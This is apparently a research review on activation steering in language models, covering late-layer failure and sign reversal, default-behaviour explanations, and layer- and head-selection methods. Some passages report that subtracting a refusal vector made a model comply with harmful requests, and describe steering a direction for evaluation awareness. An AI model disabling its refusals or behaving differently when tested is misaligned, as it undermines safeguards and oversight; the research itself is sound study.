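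If a later head suppresses the edit, the reversal should occur only in a band of layers and disappear once the edit moves past that head. Freezing the head at its unsteered output should also change the effect of the layer 25 edit from −1 to +1. These predictions distinguish the assumption from simpler explanations, such as a direct effect with the wrong sign or a lean towards a default response. If the direct effect has the wrong sign, the reversal will persist to the last layer, and freezing the head won't remove it.

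## Can a pull towards default behaviour explain failure and reversal?

Training leaves a language model with default responses, such as refusing certain requests or describing itself as an AI. According to the default-behaviour hypothesis, the model's response is nearly settled by the late layers. A vector added in the middle of the network can still change what the model goes on to compute, but one added late has to outweigh a response already in the residual stream, so it may have no effect. If the late layers also shift the residual stream back towards the default, the steering effect could reverse.

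No known paper proposes a pull towards default behaviour as an explanation for late-layer reversal, so it remains a conjecture. Some evidence suggests that late layers carry out habitual responses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that copied activations from one run into another, one layer at a time, to find the layers that affect refusal. Copying had the largest effect in late layers in all three models. But copying a late activation also copies any decision it contains, so we can't infer from this result whether adding a vector there would work.

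The published work closest to this hypothesis is on chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They ran each layer's activations through the network's output steps to see which move it would choose at that depth. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. The network usually replaced it with a quieter move, although its estimate of the chance of winning favoured the correct move in 97% of these puzzles. Late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering against this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

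So a learned preference in late layers can override a result from earlier ones, at least in this network. However, the late layers overrode the network's own solution, not an added vector, and the study does not show a steering effect changing sign with depth.

### The default as a starting score

A formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, makes the idea of a default more precise. It expresses the propensity *m*, which for two answers is the logarithm of the matching answer's odds, as

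$$m = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{k}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here *b* is the model's lean before steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and *N* is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constants γ and *k* determine how much the examples contribute, with *k* below 1 because each further example adds less. *p* is the probability of the matching answer.

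Bigelow and colleagues interpret the formula in Bayesian terms. In their account, the model assigns a probability to whether a concept applies, for instance whether it should answer as a narcissist. Steering changes the prior odds of the concept, and examples in the prompt add evidence for it.

If this is right, the probability should follow an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases, and steering should be able to replace examples. Suppose *b* is −4, γ is 1 and *k* is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 2 to the score reduces this to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36.

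The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of yes/no questions on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Results were similar in a Qwen model, a Gemma model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

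A correlation that high is fairly easy to get here, because the probabilities run from near 0 to near 1 and many S-shaped curves would fit them well. A harder test is to predict how many examples it takes to reach even odds at each steering strength. On that test, the correlation was still 0.97 in Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen.

The fit is weaker evidence about reversal. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 prompts, which can hide anti-steerable inputs. They also focused on steering strengths at which the effect kept moving in one direction, so a reversal under stronger steering would not have counted against the formula. They steered only at the best layer of each model because steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

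### What a fixed lean can hide

Suppose that steering adds 2 to the score or subtracts 2 from it, and compare three behaviours that start at different levels:

| Probability without steering | After subtracting 2 | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 50% | 12% | 88% |
| 98% | 87% | 99.7% |

The same push raises a 50% behaviour to 88% but a 2% behaviour only to 13%. If the model always gives its more likely answer, the change from 2% to 13% does not alter that answer. Raising the 2% behaviour to even odds would take a push of 3.9. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would report a failure, although the vector worked equally well in each case.

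A fixed lean of this kind can't reverse the effect. The slope of the probability is

$$\frac{dp}{d\alpha} = a\,p\,(1-p)$$

The lean *b* affects *p*, and therefore the size of the slope, which is about thirteen times smaller when *p* is 2% than when it is 50%. But *p*(1 − *p*) is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as *a*.

A fixed lean doesn't explain why depth matters either. The unsteered score is the same wherever the experimenter adds the vector, so *b* is the same for layers 12 and 25, and only *a* can differ.

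The hypothesis therefore requires late layers to change how much effect a push has. They could do this by amplifying the lead of whichever response is ahead. Suppose the default leads by 2 just before the late layers, which multiply any lead by four, so it finishes 8 ahead. A push of 3 before those layers puts the default 1 behind, which they amplify to 4, and the steered response wins. The same push after them only reduces the default's lead from 8 to 5, so the default wins. This would be a late-layer failure caused by a default, although the late push still moves the score in the intended direction.

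### How a default could contribute to reversal

A pull towards default behaviour could reverse the effect of steering only if it grew with the edit and outweighed it. Self-repair would have to overcompensate in the same way. The effect can also reverse because *a* itself is negative, as it is for inverted steering vectors, and this requires no pull towards a default.

An edit could also damage the computation that normally counteracts the default. Suppose that the pull towards the default contributes −2 to the concept's score and the prompt contributes +3, for a total of +1. Adding a vector contributes +1 but disrupts the model's use of the prompt, whose contribution falls to +0.5. The total is now −0.5, so the concept is less likely even though the vector points in the right direction. Subtracting the vector with the same disruption also lowers the score, to −2.5, so this is not a true reversal.

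Very strong steering can have a similar effect. Bigelow and colleagues found that the probabilities of both answers drifted towards 50% at extreme strengths, even with many examples in the prompt. Subtracting the vector therefore eventually makes a behaviour that starts at 2% more common. This breakdown looks more like reversal the further the default is from 50%.

### A behaviour that could hardly go lower

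*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) shows how a baseline near zero limits what an experiment can detect. It built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator, then steered models on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored how strongly each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 for none to 3 for changing the answer because of it.

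| Model | Average score without steering | Largest average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.029 | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B Think | 0.069 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B Think | 0.058 | about 0.2 |

In Qwen3-8B, steering towards evaluation had a large effect only in a narrow band of layers. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the score in any model, but in Qwen3-8B the average could have fallen by at most 0.029, about one fiftieth of the largest increase. It is therefore still unknown whether the direction can suppress evaluation awareness. A fair test would need prompts on which the model already mentions being tested. In Qwen3-32B, the effect varied irregularly across layers, and many combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers.

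The Qwen3-8B result also counts against a simple version of the default hypothesis. Without steering, 97.3% of the model's answers scored 0, but steering with one vector at one layer was enough to overcome this strong default.

The developers of the Olmo models also released versions from earlier in training, so the study was able to compare the base model, which has learned only to predict text, with versions after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the peak effect of steering grew at each stage, and the troughs at less suitable layers got deeper.

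The higher baseline after reasoning training is a simpler explanation for the deeper troughs than the idea that training creates layers that counteract steering. The average score without steering was 0.003 in the base model and 0.069 after training. Because the score can't go below zero, it could fall about twenty times as far after training.

Differences in the baselines might also explain the growing peaks. The share of answers with a score above 0 rose from 0.3% in the base model to 6.5% after reasoning training. Under the log-odds formula, a push of 3 would raise the share to 6% in the base model and 58% in the trained one. Steering could therefore look much more effective after training even if each unit of strength had the same effect on the log-odds.

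Later training also doesn't seem to have caused the tendency to avoid mentioning tests, because the base model mentioned them least. If anything, later training weakened this default.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, the peak steering effect was strongest in the base version, was weaker in the next two stages, and partly recovered after reasoning training. The abstract's statement that steering grows stronger at every stage therefore holds only for the smaller model. Baselines don't explain the difference between the models, since the larger base model also had a lower unsteered score than its later versions. The tests also covered different layers, 0 to 28 in the smaller model and only 22 to 40 in the larger one.

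### Does training make a default harder to move?

Other studies of training have mixed results. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) also tested versions of Olmo3-7B, but steered them for honesty. On the training branch that leads to an ordinary chat model, the steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.6 and then 0.3. On the reasoning branch, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. The paper suggests that safety training installs filters near the output that block attempts to change the model's persona. This explanation is close to the default hypothesis, but the scores alone don't show that such filters exist or where they are.

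Training can also make a model less responsive to a particular vector. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment that added a refusal vector while the model was trained on preferred answers. Afterwards, the same vector had less effect. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only some of the effect, so an outdated direction explains only part of the loss. Training seems to have reduced *a* in the formula, which is different from giving the model a stronger lean.

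In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) separated these two changes more directly, although they steered with prompts instead of vectors. They fine-tuned three models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side.

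The models had mostly stopped recognising which answer matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues trained them only to recognise the matching answer, much of the lost steerability returned, while the default stayed mostly the same. The strong default can't have been the only obstacle, because the models became steerable again without losing it. A similar experiment with steering vectors would show whether activation steering fails for the same reason.

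Steering can also readily weaken or strengthen some trained defaults, so a behaviour learned in training isn't necessarily hard to change. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In three models, removing one direction from the activations made these disclaimers less common and adding it made them more common, while a random direction of the same size had little effect.

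### Raising and lowering altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B and added it at layer 20 of 28 while the model played economic games. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 at a strength of 3. Subtracting the vector made it only slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. At more negative strengths, it began to give more.

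The low starting point could explain much of the asymmetry. If we treat the share of the money, roughly, as a probability, the rise from 15% to 55% is a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds. An equal shift downwards would take 15% to 2.5%, so a $40 rise would correspond to a $12.50 fall. This fits Sun and Zhang's suggestion that the model is self-interested by default. Prompts that urged it to be selfish also made little difference to its altruism ratings.

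A fixed bias can't explain why subtracting the steering vector more strongly made the model more generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so moving away from one wouldn't necessarily move the model towards the other. Another possibility is that the steering disrupted the model generally, since its answers became less coherent at high strengths and any drift towards arbitrary amounts would raise an average of $15.

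At a strength of −3, subtraction also made the model's reasoning sound more self-interested, even though it was already making the model's decisions in this game more generous. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

A separate vector for forgiveness produced a clearer mismatch. As its strength increased, a judge model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In games where the other player had betrayed its trust, the steered model's answers discussed rebuilding confidence, and it sent cautious amounts, around $30. Without steering, its answers focused more on the other player's difficulties and the possible gain from investing. The vector apparently changed how the model interpreted forgiveness, which can reverse a decision without any pull towards a default.

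### Late layers that prefer a minus sign

The best candidate for a default with a known location comes from a study of mathematical mistakes. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which a model got one plus or minus sign wrong but otherwise calculated correctly. They used five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two tasks, matrix determinants and integration by parts.

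They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured the wrong sign's lead at every layer, which is its logit minus the other sign's. For every model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in at least 70% of the errors with a clear lead. A few late layers, which they call habit layers, contributed most of the lead.

In Qwen2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 of 80 pushed towards a minus sign whichever sign the model was writing. Layer 77 pushed the other way when the model wrote a plus. The push towards minus is what one would expect from a default, because it did not depend on the problem. It was already present at layer 78 before chat training, so it probably came from ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues point out that written mathematics puts a minus sign on negative results but usually omits the plus sign on positive ones. Across all models and tasks, wrong minus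 signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491.

Layer 79 of Llama 3.3 70B instead strengthened whichever sign was already ahead. This resembles the amplification in the earlier example, although the study doesn't test how the same vector works before and after that layer.

Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus" direction at the habit layers and counted how often a wrong minus became a plus at the highest strength:

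| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 37% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 4% |

Random directions of matched size changed only 1 of 923 signs. Edits in late layers can therefore overcome a late-layer habit in four of the five models. But the edits changed signs whether or not they were wrong. In Llama, the same subtraction on the determinant task also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs.

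Phi shows how a large lead can cause failure. On determinants, its median lead for the wrong sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. About fifteen late layers contributed to this lead. A stronger intervention, which also switched off some attention heads, lowered the lead considerably but didn't change the sign. Adjusting the strength for each case changed only about half of the signs. The edits moved the logits in the right direction but rarely far enough, as the log-odds formula predicts when the lead is large.

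Steering also sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Subtracting a minus direction should make a plus sign less likely to change, and in Gemma it generally did. But in Llama, 29 of 68 wrong plus signs on the determinant task turned into minus signs. In Mistral, 21 of 38 wrong plus signs and 42 of 53 correct ones became minus signs.

These look like reversals on single inputs, at very late layers. The edit may have damaged the computation supporting the plus, so that the model fell back on its tendency to write minus. This explanation fits Mistral better, because the edit changed many signs of every kind in that model. In Llama, none of the 72 correct plus signs changed, so the damage would have to be more selective. The steering test only subtracted the direction. Adding it to the same solutions would show whether the effect reverses.

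### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Edits at late layers can fail for reasons unrelated to a default, such as the unused image tokens in *Line of Sight*. Late edits are also not always less reliable. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), edits shifted a model between sentence forms such as "gave the girl a book" and "gave a book to the girl". The intended effects were present at layer 5 and were clearer and more stable at layer 30.

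A vector's effect can also change with strength for reasons the log-odds formula leaves out. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Training selected these vectors for their unusual effects, so an ordinary mean difference may have much more regular ones. Still, they show that *a* needn't be constant and that a reversal at high strength doesn't require a default.

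A more direct test would be to run the same layer sweep on the base and post-trained versions of one model, using questions where both start with the same propensity. Examples in the prompt could help match the starting points, though they also change the activations. Ideally, each model's vector would be tried in both models, because training can change the direction. In Olmo3, the cosine similarity between the evaluation directions before and after fine-tuning was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

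Raj's layer search is a useful way to score the results because it measures the best upward and downward gains separately against the unsteered model. But those gains are differences in probability, so a behaviour that starts at 2% cannot show a downward gain above 0.02. Measuring the gains in logits would remove this limit.

The sweep should include concepts that agree with the model's default as well as concepts that oppose it. The main explanations then lead to different expectations:

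| Explanation | Expected result in logits |
|---|---|
| Fixed lean | The same slope from every starting point; only the probabilities differ |
| Late amplification of a trained default | Slopes that stay positive but shrink in late layers, more so after post-training |
| Active pushback towards a trained default | Negative late slopes after post-training, only for concepts that oppose the default |
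| Vector with the wrong sign | Negative slopes whether or not the concept opposes the default |
| General disruption | Similar changes from adding and subtracting, and from random directions that do equal damage |

A pull towards the default should help a vector that points the same way. If late steering reversed for concepts that agree with the default as well as for those that oppose it, such a pull could not be the cause. A reversal that also appeared in the base model would be evidence against post-training as the source, but the default behaviour could still come from the pretraining text, as Qwen's preference for minus signs apparently does.

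## Can success be predicted, and can a reversed effect be corrected?

Testing a steering vector thoroughly requires generating text at many layers and strengths, with both signs. Several recent methods shorten this search by taking measurements before any steering. They are fairly good at finding layers or attention heads where steering works on average, but few of the studies behind them checked for reversed effects.

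### The Linear Accessibility Profile

In April 2026, Jayadev Billa proposed the Linear Accessibility Profile in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. It relies on the logit lens, which applies the final rescaling and the unembedding to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. The main score is the share of prompts for which the correct next token already comes first:

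$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_z \big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_z = t_i\Big]$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the correct token for prompt *i*. If layer 20 already ranks the right country first for 30 of 100 prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", its score is 0.3.

The profile's other two parts are the accuracy after a small trained network has corrected the activation, and the logits' sensitivity to small random changes at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering had less effect at layers where the logits were more sensitive.

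The two accuracies define three regimes:

| Accuracy with the trained correction | Accuracy without it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer doesn't represent the concept, and no steering method will work |
| High | Low | The concept is present, but a mean difference won't work; a nonlinear method might |
| High | High | A mean difference will work |

The first prediction seems too strong, because a vector can supply information that a layer doesn't yet contain. For example, someone can add a token's unembedding row to promote that token.

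To test the main score, Billa built sets of prompts, or concept families, that each had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid". Up to 24 families gave usable results in each of five models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A family's highest score across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target word's probability.

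Families with scores near zero hardly responded to steering, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in the Llama and Qwen models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma and Pythia. In Gemma, for example, "plant or animal" scored 0.49 and gained only 0.04 in probability, while "solid or liquid" scored 0.21 and gained 0.15. Across families with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The score therefore seems more useful for ruling out concepts that will hardly respond to steering than for ranking the rest.

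Across a model's layers, the correlation between the score and the steering effect was 0.63 to 0.92. Both tend to rise with depth, and after controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation in Gemma was 0.51. Always steering at Gemma's second-to-last layer would have worked nearly as well as choosing the layer with the highest score. On five tasks, the second-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% of the best possible effect, and the highest-scoring layer achieved at least 99.6%.

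The search behind that last result excluded the final layer. On geography questions, the final layer had the highest score, but steering there had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. On arithmetic, adding the vector raised the target's probability by 0.130 at layer 23 and lowered it by about 0.003 at layer 25, the final layer. The sign changes with depth, but the decrease is far too small to count as a late-layer reversal without results for random directions and for subtracting the vector.

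### From London to Paris

Billa also tested the profile on generated text, using 20 prompts with the answer "London" and 20 with the answer "Paris". In Gemma 2 2B, adding the Paris direction at layer 22 of 26 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 changed nothing. Similarly, steering OLMo 2 1B worked at layer 13 of 16 but not at layer 8. The score was zero at both middle layers and positive at both later ones. Mean differences often get longer with depth, so stronger steering at the middle layers might also have worked.

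This success in the late layers is consistent with many behaviours responding best in the middle layers. According to the paper, the logits after steering are roughly the original logits plus the logits the vector would produce on its own. This direct effect is enough to replace one city's name with another.

When steering didn't make the target the most likely token, Billa sorted the failed prompts into four groups by their activations:

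| Type of failure | Share of failures | Measurements | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection onto the steering vector | The model lacks the relevant knowledge |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements look normal | The correct token ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | The logits are very sensitive to random pushes | The layer is unstable, and a neighbouring one may work |
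| Low engagement | About 10% | Low sensitivity and a low projection | The model isn't processing the prompt |

Here, "wrong direction" describes where the activation lies, not which way steering moves the output, so it does not mean reversal. Steering starts from prompts with a different answer, so many of them should have a negative projection even if the model has learned the subject well. The sorting also counts it as a failure when the target token's probability rises from 5% to 30% but another token is still more probable.

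Some concepts have a moderate score but steer badly. For odd and even numbers, the score was 0.27, but "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens the vector promoted, and steering had almost no effect. The paper gives "he" and "she" as another example and attributes its small gain of 0.012 to a starting probability of about 0.4. But a probability of 0.4 can still rise substantially, and the paper's results table lists the gain as 0.151, one of the larger ones.

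### Where a score based on single tokens breaks down

In four model families, the score stayed at zero for roughly the first 70% of the network. But Raj found that the best layers for steering refusal, sycophancy and five other behaviours were between 35% and 70% of the way through. For behaviours like these, choosing the layer with the highest score would probably mean steering too late in the network.

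For example, when the letters in multiple-choice questions are shuffled, the logit lens can detect the chosen letter only after the model has matched its answer to a letter. By then, a vector can only bias the model toward one letter, so the score would be highest where steering no longer works consistently. Function vectors should cause a similar problem, because almost all of their effect comes from how later layers respond to them, and the logit lens skips those layers.

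The probability of a single word can also be a poor measure of a broad property such as sentiment, because a vector can make a passage more cheerful without much affecting the word that classifies it. In Gemma 2 2B, steering changed the probability of the sentiment label, "positive" or "negative", by only 0.02. But Braun and colleagues substantially shifted the sentiment of whole summaries with ordinary mean-difference vectors, in Gemma and other models.

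*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* includes one test on a behaviour that spans a whole answer, refusal in Llama 3.2 1B. Subtracting the refusal vector at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with harmful requests, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Across the eight layers tested, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. This measure is different from the logit-lens score, so the test doesn't show that the score works for refusal. Billa suggests scoring every generated token, only the first one, or a set of words that express the concept, but leaves systematic tests for later.

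### Agreement among difference vectors

A measure that needs no target word seems better suited to behaviours that spread over an answer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues proposed one in May 2026 in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. For each of 20 concepts, such as hedging and apathy, they recorded 500 activation differences Δᵢ at the last token of the prompt. Agreement at a layer is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences:

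$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\Delta_i^{(\ell)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

They then searched for the best layer and strength with an algorithm that uses earlier trials to choose the next one. For steering, they used a different vector, averaged over the tokens of the answers. When they restricted the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, it took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best result. The quality of the final result barely changed on average.

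Robertson and colleagues attribute the saving to steering working at different layers for different concepts. In Gemma 3 27B, however, a fixed band of 15 layers, from 28 to 42, contains the best layer for 19 of the 20 concepts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best band of that width contains it for 15 of the 20. Comparing the agreement measure with a fixed middle band would show how much the measure adds.

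The restriction noticeably reduced performance in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points out of 100. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, agreement was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. Agreement at the last prompt token and agreement over the answer followed different patterns across layers, which was the warning sign. Where the two were nearly uncorrelated, including the top layers by both measures cut the number of failures in half.

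The study also measured how much the direction depends on the question. If differences from the same question have an average similarity of 0.6 and all differences together have an average of 0.5, the paper calls the ratio, 1.2, the concept's granularity. The best result for a concept tended to be worse when its granularity was higher (correlation −0.46), presumably because a single vector cannot fit every question well. Such a vector might also push some inputs the wrong way, but the study used only positive strengths and average scores, so it could not detect anti-steerable inputs or reversal.

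### Choosing heads by their effect

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose attention heads by intervening on them instead of measuring how well they detect a concept. To make a model answer in verse, for example:

1. Ask the same question with an instruction to answer in prose and with an instruction to answer in verse, and record both answers.
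2. Run the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt.
3. Score the head by the log-probability of the verse answer minus that of the prose answer.
4. Repeat this for every head, average over the prompt pairs, and steer the few percent of heads with the highest scores.

A model with 40 layers of 40 heads would need at least 1,600 such runs for each pair. A cheaper version estimates all the scores at once from the gradient. For a head with output *a*,

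$$\text{score} \approx \nabla_a \log\frac{p(\text{verse answer})}{p(\text{prose answer})}\cdot\big(a_{\text{verse}} - a_{\text{prose}}\big)$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every head. The published formula subtracts the activations in the opposite order, which would rank the heads backwards. The good results suggest that the mistake is only in the text.

The study covered verse, refusal and sycophancy in three models with about 11 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top rating for the concept, fluency and relevance. Across many settings, both versions averaged a 40% success rate, compared with 34% for heads chosen by linear probes and 27% for random heads. But for sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads could reach 100% success, so that task provides little evidence about how to choose heads.

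With the best settings, success was at least 80% in nearly every case. On new datasets it fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 prompt pairs to choose the heads and settings and to compute the vectors, so the first figures were probably too high.

Choosing the highest-scoring heads should exclude those that push towards prose, which partly corrects for inverted heads. The study measured average success and didn't test whether the excluded heads reverse the effect or become useful with the opposite sign. The spoof score of Torop and colleagues is a more direct way to find heads whose sign needs flipping.

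*COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads that best detected correct answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3 4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. Steering heads chosen by their effect on the next token's logits consistently improved accuracy in three models. The drops could come from either reversal or general damage, and subtracting the same vectors would help to distinguish the two.

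Reversing the sign of a steering direction doesn't always help. *ChainSearch* (2026) tried this with steering for correct reasoning on 512 test problems, and neither sign was consistently better. Heads whose activations best separated correct from incorrect reasoning also had no consistent advantage over random heads. Here the directions seem to have had no reliable effect to reverse.

These methods differ a great deal in what they cost:

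| Method | What it helps choose | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens score | A layer, and whether to try steering | One run per prompt, plus about 10% |
| Agreement among differences | A range of layers | 500 pairs of activations per concept, before any steering trials |
| Replacing head outputs one by one | Attention heads | At least one run per head and prompt pair |
| Gradient estimate | Attention heads | Two forward runs and one backward run per prompt pair |

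For a 32-layer model, Billa estimates that the logit-lens score takes about 30 times less computation than trying every layer. The full profile loses that advantage because measuring sensitivity takes ten partial runs at every layer. In the agreement study, each trial involved generating and judging 100 answers, which took about five minutes on one or two graphics processors. Running 5.5 fewer trials therefore saves roughly 25 minutes per search, if the search stops once it finds a good setting.

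### Steering a few heads to keep the text coherent

Another reason to steer selected heads is that editing the whole residual stream can damage the text. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the heads that add a persona, such as humorous or evil, to the residual stream. They found a layer at which the persona's mean difference abruptly changed direction. They then scored each head *i* in that layer by how much it contributed to the attention output's persona vector:

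$$s_i = \big(v_i W_i\big)\cdot v_{\text{attn}}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the mean difference in the head's output, *W*ᵢ is the matrix that converts this output into a residual-stream update, and *v*_attn is the mean difference in the output of the whole attention step. In both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas.

Izawa and colleagues tested steering at five places in the model and compared the highest average persona score each could reach while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. Steering only the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For humour in Qwen, it reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual edit to the residual stream. In Llama, editing the residual stream just after the attention step worked better for strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

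They added the vector under a neutral prompt and subtracted it under a prompt that asked for the persona, and both worked as intended on average. They didn't report slopes for individual inputs, so steering these heads may still have the opposite effect on some inputs.

When the researchers also steered heads whose persona vectors pointed against the overall attention output, the humour score fell from 60.7 to 41.1. This fits the earlier explanation of inverted heads, in which a head can detect a concept while pushing the output away from it. Steering those heads with the opposite sign would be a useful next test.

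The study also shows why benchmark scores can't replace reading the text. In Qwen, accuracy on a test of academic knowledge stayed within half a percentage point for almost every persona, even at steering strengths where the written answers were incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably reveal the incoherence either.

### Several layers and feedback

Steering at several layers may help when a single edit is too weak or fades before reaching the output. But adding an ordinary mean difference at every layer can count the same change more than once. Suppose the gap between the two classes is 4 at both layer 10 and layer 11. An edit of 4 at layer 10 might already close 3 of the gap at layer 11. Adding the full 4 there as well makes the total shift 7, which is 3 too many.

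A sequential method avoids this by adding the first vector, running the training examples through to the next layer, measuring the gap that remains there, and using that gap as the next vector. In the example, the second edit would be 1.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, extend this with the formula of a standard industrial controller. If *D*ₖ is the remaining mean difference at layer *k*, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are constants, the vector added there is

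$$v_k = c_1 D_k + c_2\,(D_0 + D_1 + \dots + D_{k-1}) + c_3\,(D_k - D_{k-1})$$

The first term responds to the current gap, the sum keeps adding to the edit if a gap persists over many layers, and the last term weakens the edit when the gap is closing quickly. With gaps of 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers and constants of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third edit is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

They tested it on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text:

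| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Vectors computed separately for each layer | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| Vectors computed in sequence | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| In sequence, with the controller | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Most of the improvement came from steering itself, and computing the vectors in sequence helped further. The controller's additional gain was about as large as the reported spread between runs. In Gemma, this gain was roughly two prompts in a thousand.

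The controller applies the same vectors to every new input, because Nguyen and colleagues compute the gaps on training data. An anti-steerable input therefore gets no correction. The method also can't detect whether the behaviour itself has reversed, because it tracks the distance to the target activations. If moving towards them suppressed the concept, the controller would keep steering in the wrong direction. Nguyen and colleagues report only average success.

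Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive vectors for many layers from fine-tuning. They train a small set of weight changes that produces the behaviour, then measure how quickly each layer's activation changes as they switch on those weight changes. The average rate of change is the steering vector for that layer. It already includes changes passed on from earlier layers, so using the vectors at every layer at once could count the same change repeatedly. Their mathematical guarantee limits the error in the activations but doesn't ensure that the behaviour moves the right way on every input.

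Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering every attention head in every layer worked as well as steering only the selected heads for some models and tasks, but not for all. They suggest that global steering suits broadly represented concepts, while weakly represented ones need a more selective edit. Inverted heads may also explain the difference, since steering every head includes any that push the wrong way.

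### A procedure for a new concept

None of these predictors replaces a direct test. Suppose someone wants a 32-layer model to admit uncertainty more often:

1. **Prepare the examples.** Write several hundred contrasting pairs and divide them into sets for computing vectors, choosing settings and final testing. Include questions on which the unsteered model could move either way, and balance the answer formats.
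2. **Sweep the layers.** Compute a vector at each layer and scale it to, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of the typical activation length there. Agreement among the differences can suggest where to start, but a search for late-layer reversal has to include the late layers as well.
3. **Test both signs on held-out inputs.** Compare addition and subtraction separately with no steering. If both lower the score, the cause is probably general disruption.
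4. **Compare with random directions.** Use at least 100, scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts as much as the real vector does.
5. **Inspect single examples.** Fit a slope for each input and check whether the negative ones share an answer format, topic or starting score.
6. **Read the generated text.** Read answers from both signs at the chosen strength, including inputs with negative slopes, without knowing which answers come from steering.

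Invented results for three layers show how to interpret the outcome:

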